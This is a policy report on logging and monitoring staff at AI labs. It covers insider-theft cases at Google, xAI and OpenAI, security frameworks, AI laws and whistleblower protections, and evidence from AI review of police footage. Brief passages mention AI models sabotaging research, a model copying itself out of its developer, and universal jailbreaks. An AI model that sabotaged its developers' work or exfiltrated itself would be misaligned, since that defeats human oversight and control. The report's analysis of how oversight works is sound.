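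Anthropic also now signs all its internal token traffic, the stream of text fragments that its models process and produce. A digital signature lets a computer verify that nobody has altered the data. Anthropic developed the system as part of a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of model weights. The system has caught one rare, harmless glitch, which is some evidence that it can detect a real discrepancy. But signing would do little to expose an engineer who used an unaltered model for a forbidden purpose, because the signatures would all be valid.

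### The insiders whom Anthropic's security standard excluded

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, which applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state from the threats it covered. The new version excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or compromised by a state.

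The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who had persistent access, or could request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. The exclusion therefore applied to some of the developers who would find it easiest to steal a model.

Anthropic gave two reasons. First, its weapons scenarios involve large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft of the model's weights, and that the few employees capable of theft didn't significantly change the risk. Second, for models that can do AI research, it was mainly worried that the models themselves would sabotage its work, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

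One weakness of the first argument is that a single thief could publish the weights. Having few capable employees makes a theft less likely, but it doesn't limit how many people could use the model afterwards. Anthropic could also fix a jailbreak, but it could not take back published weights. However, the exclusion only limited which attackers the standard had to withstand, and Anthropic could still monitor the excluded people.

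The current policy, which took effect in July 2026, still relies on the ASL-3 protections and neither renews nor withdraws the exclusion. Its more direct provisions on insiders concern a later stage, when AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers then be able to make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The controls would have to apply to everyone, including the chief executive and the engineers with the most access.

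This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it unconditionally. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it makes a firmer commitment to delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The "eyes on everything" plan, by contrast, doesn't depend on competitors.

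Including the chief executive is sensible because executives can usually overrule the people who review the records. In the banking cases, some senior supervisors responsible for enforcing the rule on messages broke it themselves. A log of executives' conduct is unlikely to deter them unless someone they can't fire reads it.

### RAND's security levels and other companies' controls

Anthropic's policy uses a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which defines five security levels by the kind of attack a company could probably stop.

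| RAND security level | Attacks the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking organizations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organizations |

Protection against insiders appears at the third level, SL3, so a standard that excludes sophisticated insiders falls short of that level in this respect. Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that can automate AI research.

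Other companies' published commitments vary in how specific they are. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) is one of the clearer accounts of access control. Access to storage containing model weights requires approval from more than one person and expires after a set time. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) calls for protection against most cybercrime groups and insider threats for models that pose a high risk. For those that pose a critical risk, Microsoft expects to need tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging.

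Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends security levels on RAND's scale, from SL2 for some dangerous capabilities to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) restricts the most dangerous models to a small number of experts. In its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), xAI aims to prevent theft by a motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state.

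These commitments are hard to compare because some companies commit to a specific control, while others commit to stopping a type of attacker. An auditor can easily check whether two people approved each request for access. Checking whether a company can stop most insiders is much harder, since the company might never learn about those who succeeded. Two-person approval also adds little if approvers grant every request without reading it, so a company should count how often they refuse or ask questions.

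### Evaluators who work inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require some redactions. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

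METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published a critical review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, and then an updated review that anticipated changes to the report.

Embedded evaluators mainly assess the risks from AI models and haven't yet published a study of whether staff follow rules. But they could provide a check that a company's own security team can't, by finding out whether the promised records exist and whether anyone acts on them. The Justice Department's lawyers played a similar role at the FBI when they learned of a search filter that hadn't been recorded in the logs. The evaluators are also insiders with access to sensitive systems, so a company would need to record their work too.

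The public may still see little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment of the redacted evidence, much of which METR thought had several plausible interpretations.

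Anthropic's policy also provides for an outside reviewer to assess, about once a year, whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. In its own review of its first year under the policy, the company found a few lapses, including one set of evaluations completed three days late, and concluded that it needed to track compliance better. These were organizational failures rather than individual misconduct, but they are among the few published facts about whether an AI developer follows its own rules. Dates and required steps are also easy to verify from records.

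### Security rules in California, New York and the EU

The main AI laws require companies to protect model weights from insiders, but not to keep a continuous record of everything developers do. Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026) summarizes the rules for lab staff.

California's law, SB 53, applies to developers who have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company.

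The company then has to follow its own framework and can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company large enough to need a framework, although repeated violations would cost more. Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to write vague ones. A company that commits to reviewing every access to model weights within a day breaks the law each time it takes two days, so it runs much less risk of a fine if it commits only to reviewing access "as appropriate".

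Anthropic deals with SB 53 in documents separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so the policy's goal of recording all critical development work probably isn't legally binding unless those documents also include it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes somewhat stronger rules that would require developers to secure their whole development environment against external and internal threats, test their defenses regularly, and share details with a government agency on request.

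New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar to California's SB 53 but requires more detailed safety frameworks. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, instead of the 15 days California usually allows.

In the EU, a code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, must specify which attackers their security will stop. These must include insiders, as well as outside attackers who don't work for a state. The code also treats a model that copies itself out of the company as an insider threat. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. Enforcement was due to begin in August 2026.

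A company that found an insider had stolen model weights would face different reporting duties in California and the EU.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company report stolen weights? | If the unauthorized access leads to death or injury | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 5 days |

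If an employee copied a model for a competitor and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would therefore not require the company to report the theft. The EU rule is stricter, but it also depends on the company noticing the theft. This is one reason to keep and review access logs even when no law specifically requires them.

### Logging duties for high-risk AI systems

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, so that events are recorded automatically throughout the systems' lifetime. Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for organizations that use the systems.

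These logs mostly show what the system did rather than what its operator did. For example, a record that a hiring tool rejected an applicant wouldn't necessarily show who opened the applicant's file or changed the tool's settings. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act also requires the logs to identify the people who verified each result.

The Act originally scheduled these duties to start applying to most high-risk systems on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. An operator's current obligations therefore depend on the outcome of that proposal.

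The same part of the Act could also limit how companies monitor their staff. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behavior. If an AI company used a model to search its European employees' logs for concerning conduct, that system might count as high-risk. The company would then have to keep the system's logs, assign competent people to oversee it, and tell the affected employees before using it.

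## Insider cases and surveillance disputes at AI companies

AI companies' policies describe the records they plan to keep, and a few court cases show how such records worked in practice. A case can show that a log led investigators to a theft or that nobody read the log in time, but not how often recording deters theft, because a deterred theft produces no court case.

Suppose that at each of two labs, ten engineers would steal files if nobody kept logs. At the first lab, logging deters nine of them and catches the tenth. At the second, it deters nobody, catches one and misses the other nine. Each lab ends up with one public case, although logging prevented theft only at the first.

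### Linwei Ding's uploads from Google

Linwei Ding was a Google engineer who worked on software for the data centers that train AI models, so he had permission to read confidential material about them. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google logged employees' network activity, including file transfers to outside storage services, and kept badge times and login locations in a database. Programs and human analysts regularly checked this data for signs of malicious activity.

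According to the indictment, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023 without Google noticing. In December 2023, while in China, he uploaded more files to a second account. Google detected this within six days and questioned him. Ding said he had uploaded the files as evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies of the company's non-public information.

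He didn't mention the earlier uploads, and Google found them only about three weeks later, after he had resigned and it had learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. Google suspended his access and searched his network history, which showed that the first upload was 19 months old.

The three-week delay may have mattered. According to trial evidence described in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. Google had already questioned him when he made the download. If Google had searched his full history when it first became suspicious, it could have confronted him about the older files before then, though they were already in an account he controlled.

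Google therefore had a record of the uploads but didn't recognize them as theft until it had another reason to look. Its badge data also wrongly placed Ding in his California office on three days when he was in China, and investigators discovered the error by watching footage from the building's entrance.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August, the judge acquitted him of espionage because there was too little evidence about the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stand, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports. Google's logs could help prove what Ding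 took, but more logging would probably not have shown whom he meant to help, since his dealings with investors were outside the company.

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Miller (2026) reports that the judge sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The judge also imposed a fine, which was $2,500 according to Miller and $25,000 according to Business Today (2026). An engineer considering a similar theft might conclude from the case either that Google eventually detects such thefts or that detection can take a year and a half.

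### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li was one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, where he helped develop and train its Grok models. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on July 25, 2025. He resigned three days later, after accepting a job at OpenAI. On August 1, his last day, he signed a statement saying he had returned all company documents.

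xAI says it discovered the copying on August 11, during a routine review of logs from software designed to detect and prevent such transfers. The software evidently hadn't prevented this one. According to the company, Li then admitted the copying in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present. But xAI couldn't inspect the main account that it believed held the files, because Li had changed the password and his lawyer said he didn't remember the new one. All of this is xAI's side of the story.

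Prosecutors allege that Ding disguised his copying, and xAI alleges the same of Li, which would have made the copying harder for routine monitoring to spot. If xAI's account is right, its review found Li's copying after 17 days, much sooner than Google found Ding's first uploads, but Li had already been gone for ten days.

A review triggered by his resignation could have found the transfer while he still worked there. Such reviews needn't be expensive. A lab with 2,000 employees that loses a tenth of them each year would have to review about four people a week.

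xAI also sued OpenAI, and its own logs were of limited use there, since they couldn't show what a competitor had done. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports that a judge dismissed the case twice. The judge considered it a routine part of hiring for OpenAI to ask Li about past projects.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on October 9. According to the prosecution's account in the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), someone installed the device about two days before staff found it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) that Alfozan pleaded not guilty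 to the single charge of intercepting oral communications.

The OpenAI conference room had no camera when the listening device was placed there, but the complaint cites other records, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it. He had also allegedly used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says that camera filmed him checking behind the television.

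If the allegations are true, the cameras already in the building didn't deter him. They seem to have been useful mainly after staff found the device, when investigators had a reason to examine particular footage. The new camera could provide more specific evidence because OpenAI already knew where to point it. A permanent camera might have recorded the installation, but it would also have filmed executives' confidential meetings, creating another recording worth stealing. Logging who enters the room would avoid this problem.

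The records don't make clear what the device was for, and the complaint doesn't describe what Alfozan might have wanted to do with any recordings. OpenAI says it has no sign that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. His lawyer argued in November that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to assume the investigation was complete. A judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that the government has asked for his return to custody.

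| Conduct | What first revealed it | Time until discovery | What the records achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's uploads in 2022–23 | A search of his history, after news of his Chinese start-up | 19 months from the first upload | Showed what he had taken |
| Ding's upload in December 2023 | Google's monitoring | At most 6 days | Led to an interview, but not to the earlier uploads |
| Li's copying (alleged) | Routine log review | 17 days | Led to an alleged admission and a lawsuit |
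| The device at OpenAI (Alfozan denies the charge) | Staff found the device | About 2 days | Helped OpenAI identify a suspect |

### Objections to tracking software

Staff at AI companies have also objected to being monitored. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had told workers who train its Grok chatbot to install software that tracks their computer activity, and that some objected to having it on their personal computers. In 2026, news outlets reported that Meta was capturing its employees' computer activity.

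Neither dispute shows whether tracking changed compliance, but both show why the purpose of a record matters to the people being recorded. A log of who exported model weights has an obvious security use. A company could use a record of every click to measure productivity, train an AI model or investigate an employee, and staff can't tell which from the software alone. That uncertainty could also affect their conduct, since people under surveillance in Thiel and colleagues' experiment cheated less when the person in charge treated them respectfully.

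A company could reduce the suspicion by stating one purpose for each record and requiring separate approval for any other use. It would then have to follow that rule even when a record could help with something else, such as finding out who had spoken to a journalist.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, the day of Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

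The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with the evaluator METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

These accounts may be compatible, since the researchers could have broken a rule on handling information while doing what they understood to be their job. Outsiders can't judge this without knowing what the researchers shared, what permission they had, and how OpenAI treats other people who share similar material. Complete records could show these facts, but not whether the rule was reasonable.

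Even if OpenAI is right about the facts, the dismissals could discourage other employees from raising concerns, especially if the company records every message. Most colleagues won't see the evidence, but they will know that three safety researchers lost their jobs and that one attributes the dismissal to conversations with an outside evaluator. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have measured whether the dismissals have had this effect.

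### How recording could reduce reports

Recording raises the chance of identifying people who break rules, but it can do the same for people who report breaches. Suppose an engineer who reports a breach would lose $200,000 in pay and shares if a manager found out and retaliated. If the chance of this is 0.5 percent, the expected loss is $1,000, which a conscientious engineer might accept. If fuller records raise the chance to 10 percent, the expected loss is $20,000.

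If fuller recording discourages staff from reporting breaches, a company could end up detecting fewer of them. In an invented example, staff commit 100 breaches a year. Colleagues report 30, and log reviews catch a tenth of the other 70, for a total of 37. If fuller recording lets reviewers catch a quarter of unreported breaches but halves reports to 15, the total is about 36. This example leaves out any breaches that the recording deters. But the lost reports could also be the more important ones, such as a report that an executive pressed a team to play down a worrying test result, which might leave nothing unusual in the logs.

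Evidence from financial whistleblowing suggests that people who report internally are more likely to suffer retaliation, probably because employers can't easily retaliate against people they don't know about. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), from AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, cites figures from the SEC, the US securities regulator. The whistleblower had first reported internally in 75 percent of successful cases in 2021 and in 95 percent of documented retaliation cases. If both figures described the same group of people, those who reported internally would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who didn't. This is only a rough indication, because the figures describe different groups.

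An anonymous reporting channel helps only if other records don't reveal who used it. AIWI reports that Anthropic uses an outside company's tool for anonymous reports about breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The reports go to the executive responsible for the policy, or to the company's president if they concern that executive. If a company recorded employees' screens or web traffic, it would have to exclude the reporting tool from the recording, or staff would have good reason to doubt that their reports were anonymous.

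According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI's whistleblowing channels run through its legal team, which would also defend the company against a complaint. The article also notes that most OpenAI staff have no fixed employment term and could lose valuable future payouts if fired.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53 gives special protection to employees who assess or manage risk, as Kodama and Chen explain. If these employees have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, the employer may not retaliate against them for reporting it to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to deal with it.

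An older law protects other California employees who report conduct by their employer that they reasonably believe is illegal. This protection matters more at AI companies now that SB 53 has made large developers' published safety frameworks legally binding. If a framework requires a test before release and an engineer sees a team skip it, the engineer can report this to a government agency or a supervisor, even if the engineer doesn't work in risk management.

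SB 53 also requires large developers to give risk staff an internal channel for anonymous reports and to send monthly updates to anyone who files one. In August 2026, staff whose contracts fall under EU law gained enforceable protection for reporting AI Act violations. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice also promised not to retaliate against people who give regulators information about severe risks.

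These protections depend on who receives the information. The California provisions that Kodama and Chen describe cover reports to public authorities and to certain people within the company, but don't mention journalists or independent evaluators such as METR. An employee who gives an evaluator more information than the company has authorized may therefore have less protection than one who takes the same concern to the attorney general, although other laws or a contract could apply.

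The law also prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns, but it does not prohibit identifying them. A company may lawfully log the message in which an employee raises a concern, and the employee may later have to show that they were dismissed for raising it. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would add federal protection, but in late 2025 *Transformer* considered it unlikely to pass soon.

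### Which laws require notice of monitoring

Four US states have laws specifically on the electronic monitoring of employees, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins.

| State | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| Connecticut | Give written notice in advance and post it where staff can see it |
| Delaware | Show an electronic notice at least once a day, or give one written notice that the employee acknowledges |
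| New York | Give written notice on hiring, obtain an acknowledgment and post the notice |
| Maine | Give written or electronic notice before monitoring begins |

California, where many of the largest AI companies are headquartered, isn't on the list. But its privacy rules require businesses to give notice before using automated technology to make significant decisions about people. This requirement could apply if an AI system's flags influenced a dismissal.

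The notice laws also have exceptions. Connecticut lets employers monitor without notice when they have reasonable grounds to suspect certain kinds of misconduct. Delaware and New York exempt processes that maintain or protect computer systems and don't target a particular person, so some security logging may not require notice in those states.

Telling staff about logging can help it deter violations, but the notice New York requires is very general. It warns staff that the employer may monitor any call, email or internet use at any time by any lawful means. An engineer can't tell from it how likely anyone is to review the logs, or whether a message to the attorney general would stand out. Delaware's option of daily notice might work better as a reminder, though people could soon stop reading it.

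### When records protect the person who reports

Complete records can also help whistleblowers. An engineer who says a manager canceled a safety test has a much stronger case if the system recorded the cancellation. Records can also show that the engineer had permission to open the relevant files, or that complaints about their work began only after the report. People in other occupations have seen this benefit. Some FBI staff appreciated having to write down reasons for their searches, and police officers in Rio who had experienced more hostility from residents recorded more.

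This protection depends on who can search the records. If each engineer at a lab makes 2,000 logged decisions a year and breaks a minor rule in 1 percent of them, each will have about 20 breaches on record. A company could then search only the records of engineers who had raised concerns, and fire them for real breaches while ignoring the same conduct by their colleagues.

An outside investigator could detect this by examining the same number of records from randomly chosen colleagues and comparing how the company responded to similar breaches. This would require the company to keep its logs after a dispute begins and record who searches them. The reporting employee or their representative would also need a way to obtain the relevant entries without the company choosing which to hand over.

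## Applying the findings to AI labs and operators

Researchers have not studied any occupation that closely matches AI work, but individual breaches at an AI company often resemble breaches elsewhere. Whether a finding applies to AI companies depends largely on who controls the recorder, whether the recording shows the breach, how clear the rule is, and how often people break it. The table compares three breaches at AI companies with unjustified police force. Its frequencies for AI staff are guesses because no AI company appears to publish breach rates.

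| Conduct | Who controls the recorder? | Does the record reveal a breach? | How clear is the rule? | How often do people break it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An officer uses unjustified force | Usually the officer | Often, but someone has to judge the footage | Depends on what was reasonable at the time | Rarely, since officers use any force in under 2 percent of encounters |
| A developer skips an approval | The company's systems and their administrators | Yes, if a program compares training runs with approvals | Very clear | Probably often |
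| An operator reads a user's conversation without a work reason | The company's systems and their administrators | Only alongside information about the operator's tasks | Mostly clear | Unknown, but a recurring problem in hospitals |
| A developer steals model weights | The company's systems and their administrators | It shows the copying, but often not the purpose | Very clear | Very rarely |

Cameras tended to work worse where officers chose when to record. AI companies have their clearest advantage here, because most engineers can't switch off an audit log. But administrators may be able to change the logs of their own work. If 30 of a lab's 3,000 staff can do this, the log is reliable for the other 99 percent, but those 30 probably include some of the people with the widest access to model weights. Audit logs also don't record what happens outside the company's systems, such as a developer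 explaining a secret training method to a competitor over dinner.

Deterrence should also work better on an engineer thinking of skipping an approval than on an officer in a confrontation, because the engineer has more time to think. Cameras may also make the public behave better, but that benefit won't carry over. Chatbot users don't know when a support specialist opens their conversation, so logging the specialist can't change what the users do.

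### What happens when AI reviews every recording

Police departments, communities and prosecutors often review less than 5 percent of camera footage, the criminologist Michael White says in Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?* AI can review all of it. Researchers have tested the effects of AI review in randomized trials of Truleo, a program that analyzes what people say in the footage. It rates how professionally officers speak, flags encounters for supervisors, and can automatically email praise to officers who score well.

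These trials are closer to an AI lab's situation than trials that compare officers with and without cameras. The software scored the comparison officers too, so both groups were already recording. The researchers changed the review and feedback, much as a lab would if it added AI review to its existing logs.

*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports two such trials, which the researchers registered in advance. The software rated fewer encounters as unprofessional in a department under a consent decree, a court-enforced reform agreement, and more encounters as highly professional in an agency without outside oversight. NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024), which describes early results, identifies the agencies as the police in Aurora, Colorado, and the sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina. The Denver Post's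 *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* reports that incidents of profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language among 220 Aurora officers fell by 57 percent over six months.

The results are hard to interpret because the software that influenced the officers also measured the improvement. Officers earned points for professionalism by using more than 25 words to explain something, and some told the researchers that they were deliberately doing what the software rewarded. Longer explanations may well help keep people calm, but the scores could rise without any other change in conduct. Similarly, an AI lab that scored engineers' written reasons for opening sensitive files could get longer reasons that are no better.

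A six-month trial in two Arizona departments, with just under 100 officers between them, also measured outcomes that didn't depend on the software's scores. *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports that officers using Truleo were more likely to receive high professionalism ratings, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in one department. It also fell in some analyses that combined the two, but those results were sensitive to corrections for testing many outcomes. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that AI review changes more than the way officers talk. Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, has also financially supported Truleo.

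### How accurate the reviews are

AI models have had trouble with police video. In *EgoPolice*, Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues (2026) used 185 hours of public footage, labeled by students, to test whether models could recognize actions such as running, handcuffing someone or drawing a weapon. The most accurate of the 12 models identified what was happening in a one-minute clip about 77 percent of the time, and the least accurate 11 percent, according to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*. Even the best models struggled to recognize a drawn weapon.

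These results are a poor guide to how well AI would review a lab's logs in late 2026. The models included Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1, which date from 2025, and newer models may do much better. Most logs are also text, which is easier to analyze than dark, shaky video.

The *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* is more relevant because it used transcripts to look for conduct that officers had mislabeled. New York police must document every stop in which they detain someone, but they sometimes label a stop as a casual encounter. A Stanford-affiliated team trained models on encounters that experts had already classified. The best model distinguished undocumented stops from real casual encounters 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Denerstein (2026), the department's court-appointed monitor, submitted the results to a federal court.

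Even a model this fallible can help reviewers choose which recordings to check. The monitor's team reviewed 1,156 randomly chosen recordings and found that 18.7 percent showed undocumented stops. Among the 300 of these that a related model rated most suspicious, the figure was 36.3 percent, and those 300 included half of all the undocumented stops in the sample. Finding as many by random review would take about 580 recordings, so the model would cut the work roughly in half. The model had more trouble finding the remaining stops, possibly because some evidence, such as several officers surrounding a person, doesn't appear in a transcript.

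AI scores can also be good enough for a lab to compare teams but too unreliable for judging one engineer, because errors partly cancel out across a group. *Artificial intelligence in police research* used a commercial program, TrustStat, to reanalyze footage from a trial of de-escalation training. Both the program's scores and the human coders' observations showed that the training improved how officers communicated. But the scores were only weakly correlated with the observations. One of the strongest correlations, between the program's respect score and whether an officer repeated commands, was −0.38, so each measure accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation in the other.

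Another evaluation, *Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (2026), found no significant difference between TrustStat's ratings and those of 66 human coders. But it used only ten selected videos, too few to show that the ratings agree in general, and the company that makes TrustStat was part of the research team. The company also declined to explain how it calculates the scores, citing trade secrets, so an engineer accused because of a score would find it very hard to challenge.

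### False alarms when wrongdoers are rare

Even an accurate screening program will mostly flag innocent people if very few staff have done anything wrong. Suppose 3 of a lab's 3,000 staff are stealing files, and a program that screens everyone once a year detects 90 percent of thieves and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent staff. On average, each screening will flag 2.7 thieves (3 × 0.9) and about 30 innocent people (2,997 × 0.01).

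If the lab screens everyone each month with the same 1 percent false-alarm rate, it will get about 360 false alerts a year. The table assumes that the monthly screens together still detect 90 percent of thieves over the year, and counts each thief once. The last row applies the yearly screen to a more common breach, skipped approvals, and assumes that 300 of the staff commit it.

| Screening | People correctly flagged per year | False alerts per year | Chance that an alert is correct |
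|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, for 3 thieves | 2.7 | 30 | 8% |
| Monthly, for 3 thieves | 2.7 | 360 | 0.7% |
| Yearly, for 300 people who skip approvals | 270 | 27 | 91% |

If each alert takes four hours to investigate, the 30 false alerts a month would take 1,440 hours a year, or 36 working weeks. If the errors fall on people at random each month, the program will flag about 340 innocent people at least once during the year. If it always misjudges the same unusual jobs, it will flag the same 30 or so people every month. The lab could correct this by giving the program more information about those jobs.

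Monthly screening can still be worthwhile because it may catch a thief up to 11 months earlier. To keep the total at 30 false alerts a year, the lab would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.08 percent per screen. It could also add a second check. If this dismissed 90 percent of the false alerts and kept 90 percent of the correct ones, 36 false alerts and 2.4 correct ones would remain. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both use the same AI model. Comparing alerts with project assignments would be better, since the assignments come from a different source.

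The lab should match its response to the chance that an alert is correct. If the chance is 8 percent, the lab could reasonably ask the engineer a question but not suspend access, unless other evidence suggested a theft was under way. If it is 91 percent, the lab could automatically tell the engineer that an approval seems to be missing and invite a correction.

### How to design the recording

A lab should automatically record critical actions, such as exporting weights or launching large training runs, and the person being recorded shouldn't be able to turn this off. In Rio, a rule requiring police officers to film their whole shifts failed largely because they could still switch off the cameras. Most of the evidence on limiting people's control over recording comes from non-randomized comparisons, but automatic recording should cost a lab relatively little because its systems already handle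 these actions.

Someone other than the people being logged should hold the logs. No study appears to have tested this, so the main argument for it is the obvious risk of tampering. A lab could immediately copy each entry to a separate store that its administrators can't edit. A small group reporting to the board could run the store, and someone outside that group would need to check the group's access. The public version of Anthropic's plan for central records, which omits some security details, doesn't specify who would hold the records.

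The lab also needs to review some records at random, even if AI examines all of them. The New York monitor's team reviews 400 recordings a year, enough to estimate an undocumented-stop rate of 18.7 percent to within about 4 percentage points. Reviewing only the most suspicious recordings would find more violations but couldn't by itself give an unbiased estimate of how common they are. If an AI lab relied only on alerts, it couldn't tell whether a fall in detected violations meant that staff were behaving better or had learned what the AI misses. *Use AI to analyze bodyworn camera footage*, by Stanford-affiliated researchers in Vital City, recommends AI for finding likely violations and random audits for measuring baseline rates.

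Labs and operators should tell staff about a likely breach promptly, preferably within a day. Warning emails sharply reduced repeated snooping by hospital employees, and hand washing improved after staff began to see their results. The message should name the action and the rule rather than give a professionalism score, which people can raise by learning the scoring system. A bank that runs a chatbot could do this cheaply by checking whether each conversation a support specialist opens matches a customer request, and emailing the specialist if it doesn't.

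Whether staff accept being recorded may depend on limits on how the company can use the records. Seattle's police union learned from media reports that the department was trying Truleo, and its president accused the department of spying on officers. The department canceled the contract in early 2023. The president told NHPR that he didn't oppose the software but wanted the union to negotiate its use. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil-liberties evaluation of Truleo, recommends independent testing of its claimed benefits, democratic authorization and continuing transparency. A lab could similarly agree with staff on who may search its records and for what purposes, and log every search. The evidence that such limits improve compliance is indirect.

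Recording needs to cover executives as well, since some of the bankers who broke the rule on messages were responsible for enforcing it. Whoever reviews executives' records should report to the board or an outside body.

### A trial of review and feedback

An AI lab could test much of this without turning off recording for anyone. It would randomly assign half its teams to ordinary review, in which people check 2 percent of records, and half to full review, in which AI examines every record and people check its alerts. Separately, it would randomly choose half the teams to receive prompt feedback about breaches, creating four groups in all. Every team would know how the lab reviewed its records.

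The main outcome could be the number of training runs launched without approval. Software can count these the same way for every team, so the fully reviewed teams won't look worse merely because reviewers find more of their breaches. Independent auditors would receive the results and withhold them from managers during the trial unless a breach was dangerous.

The trial has to be large enough to distinguish a real improvement from chance. If breaches occur independently, the amount of staff time needed in each arm is

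staff-months per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a + b) / (a − b)²

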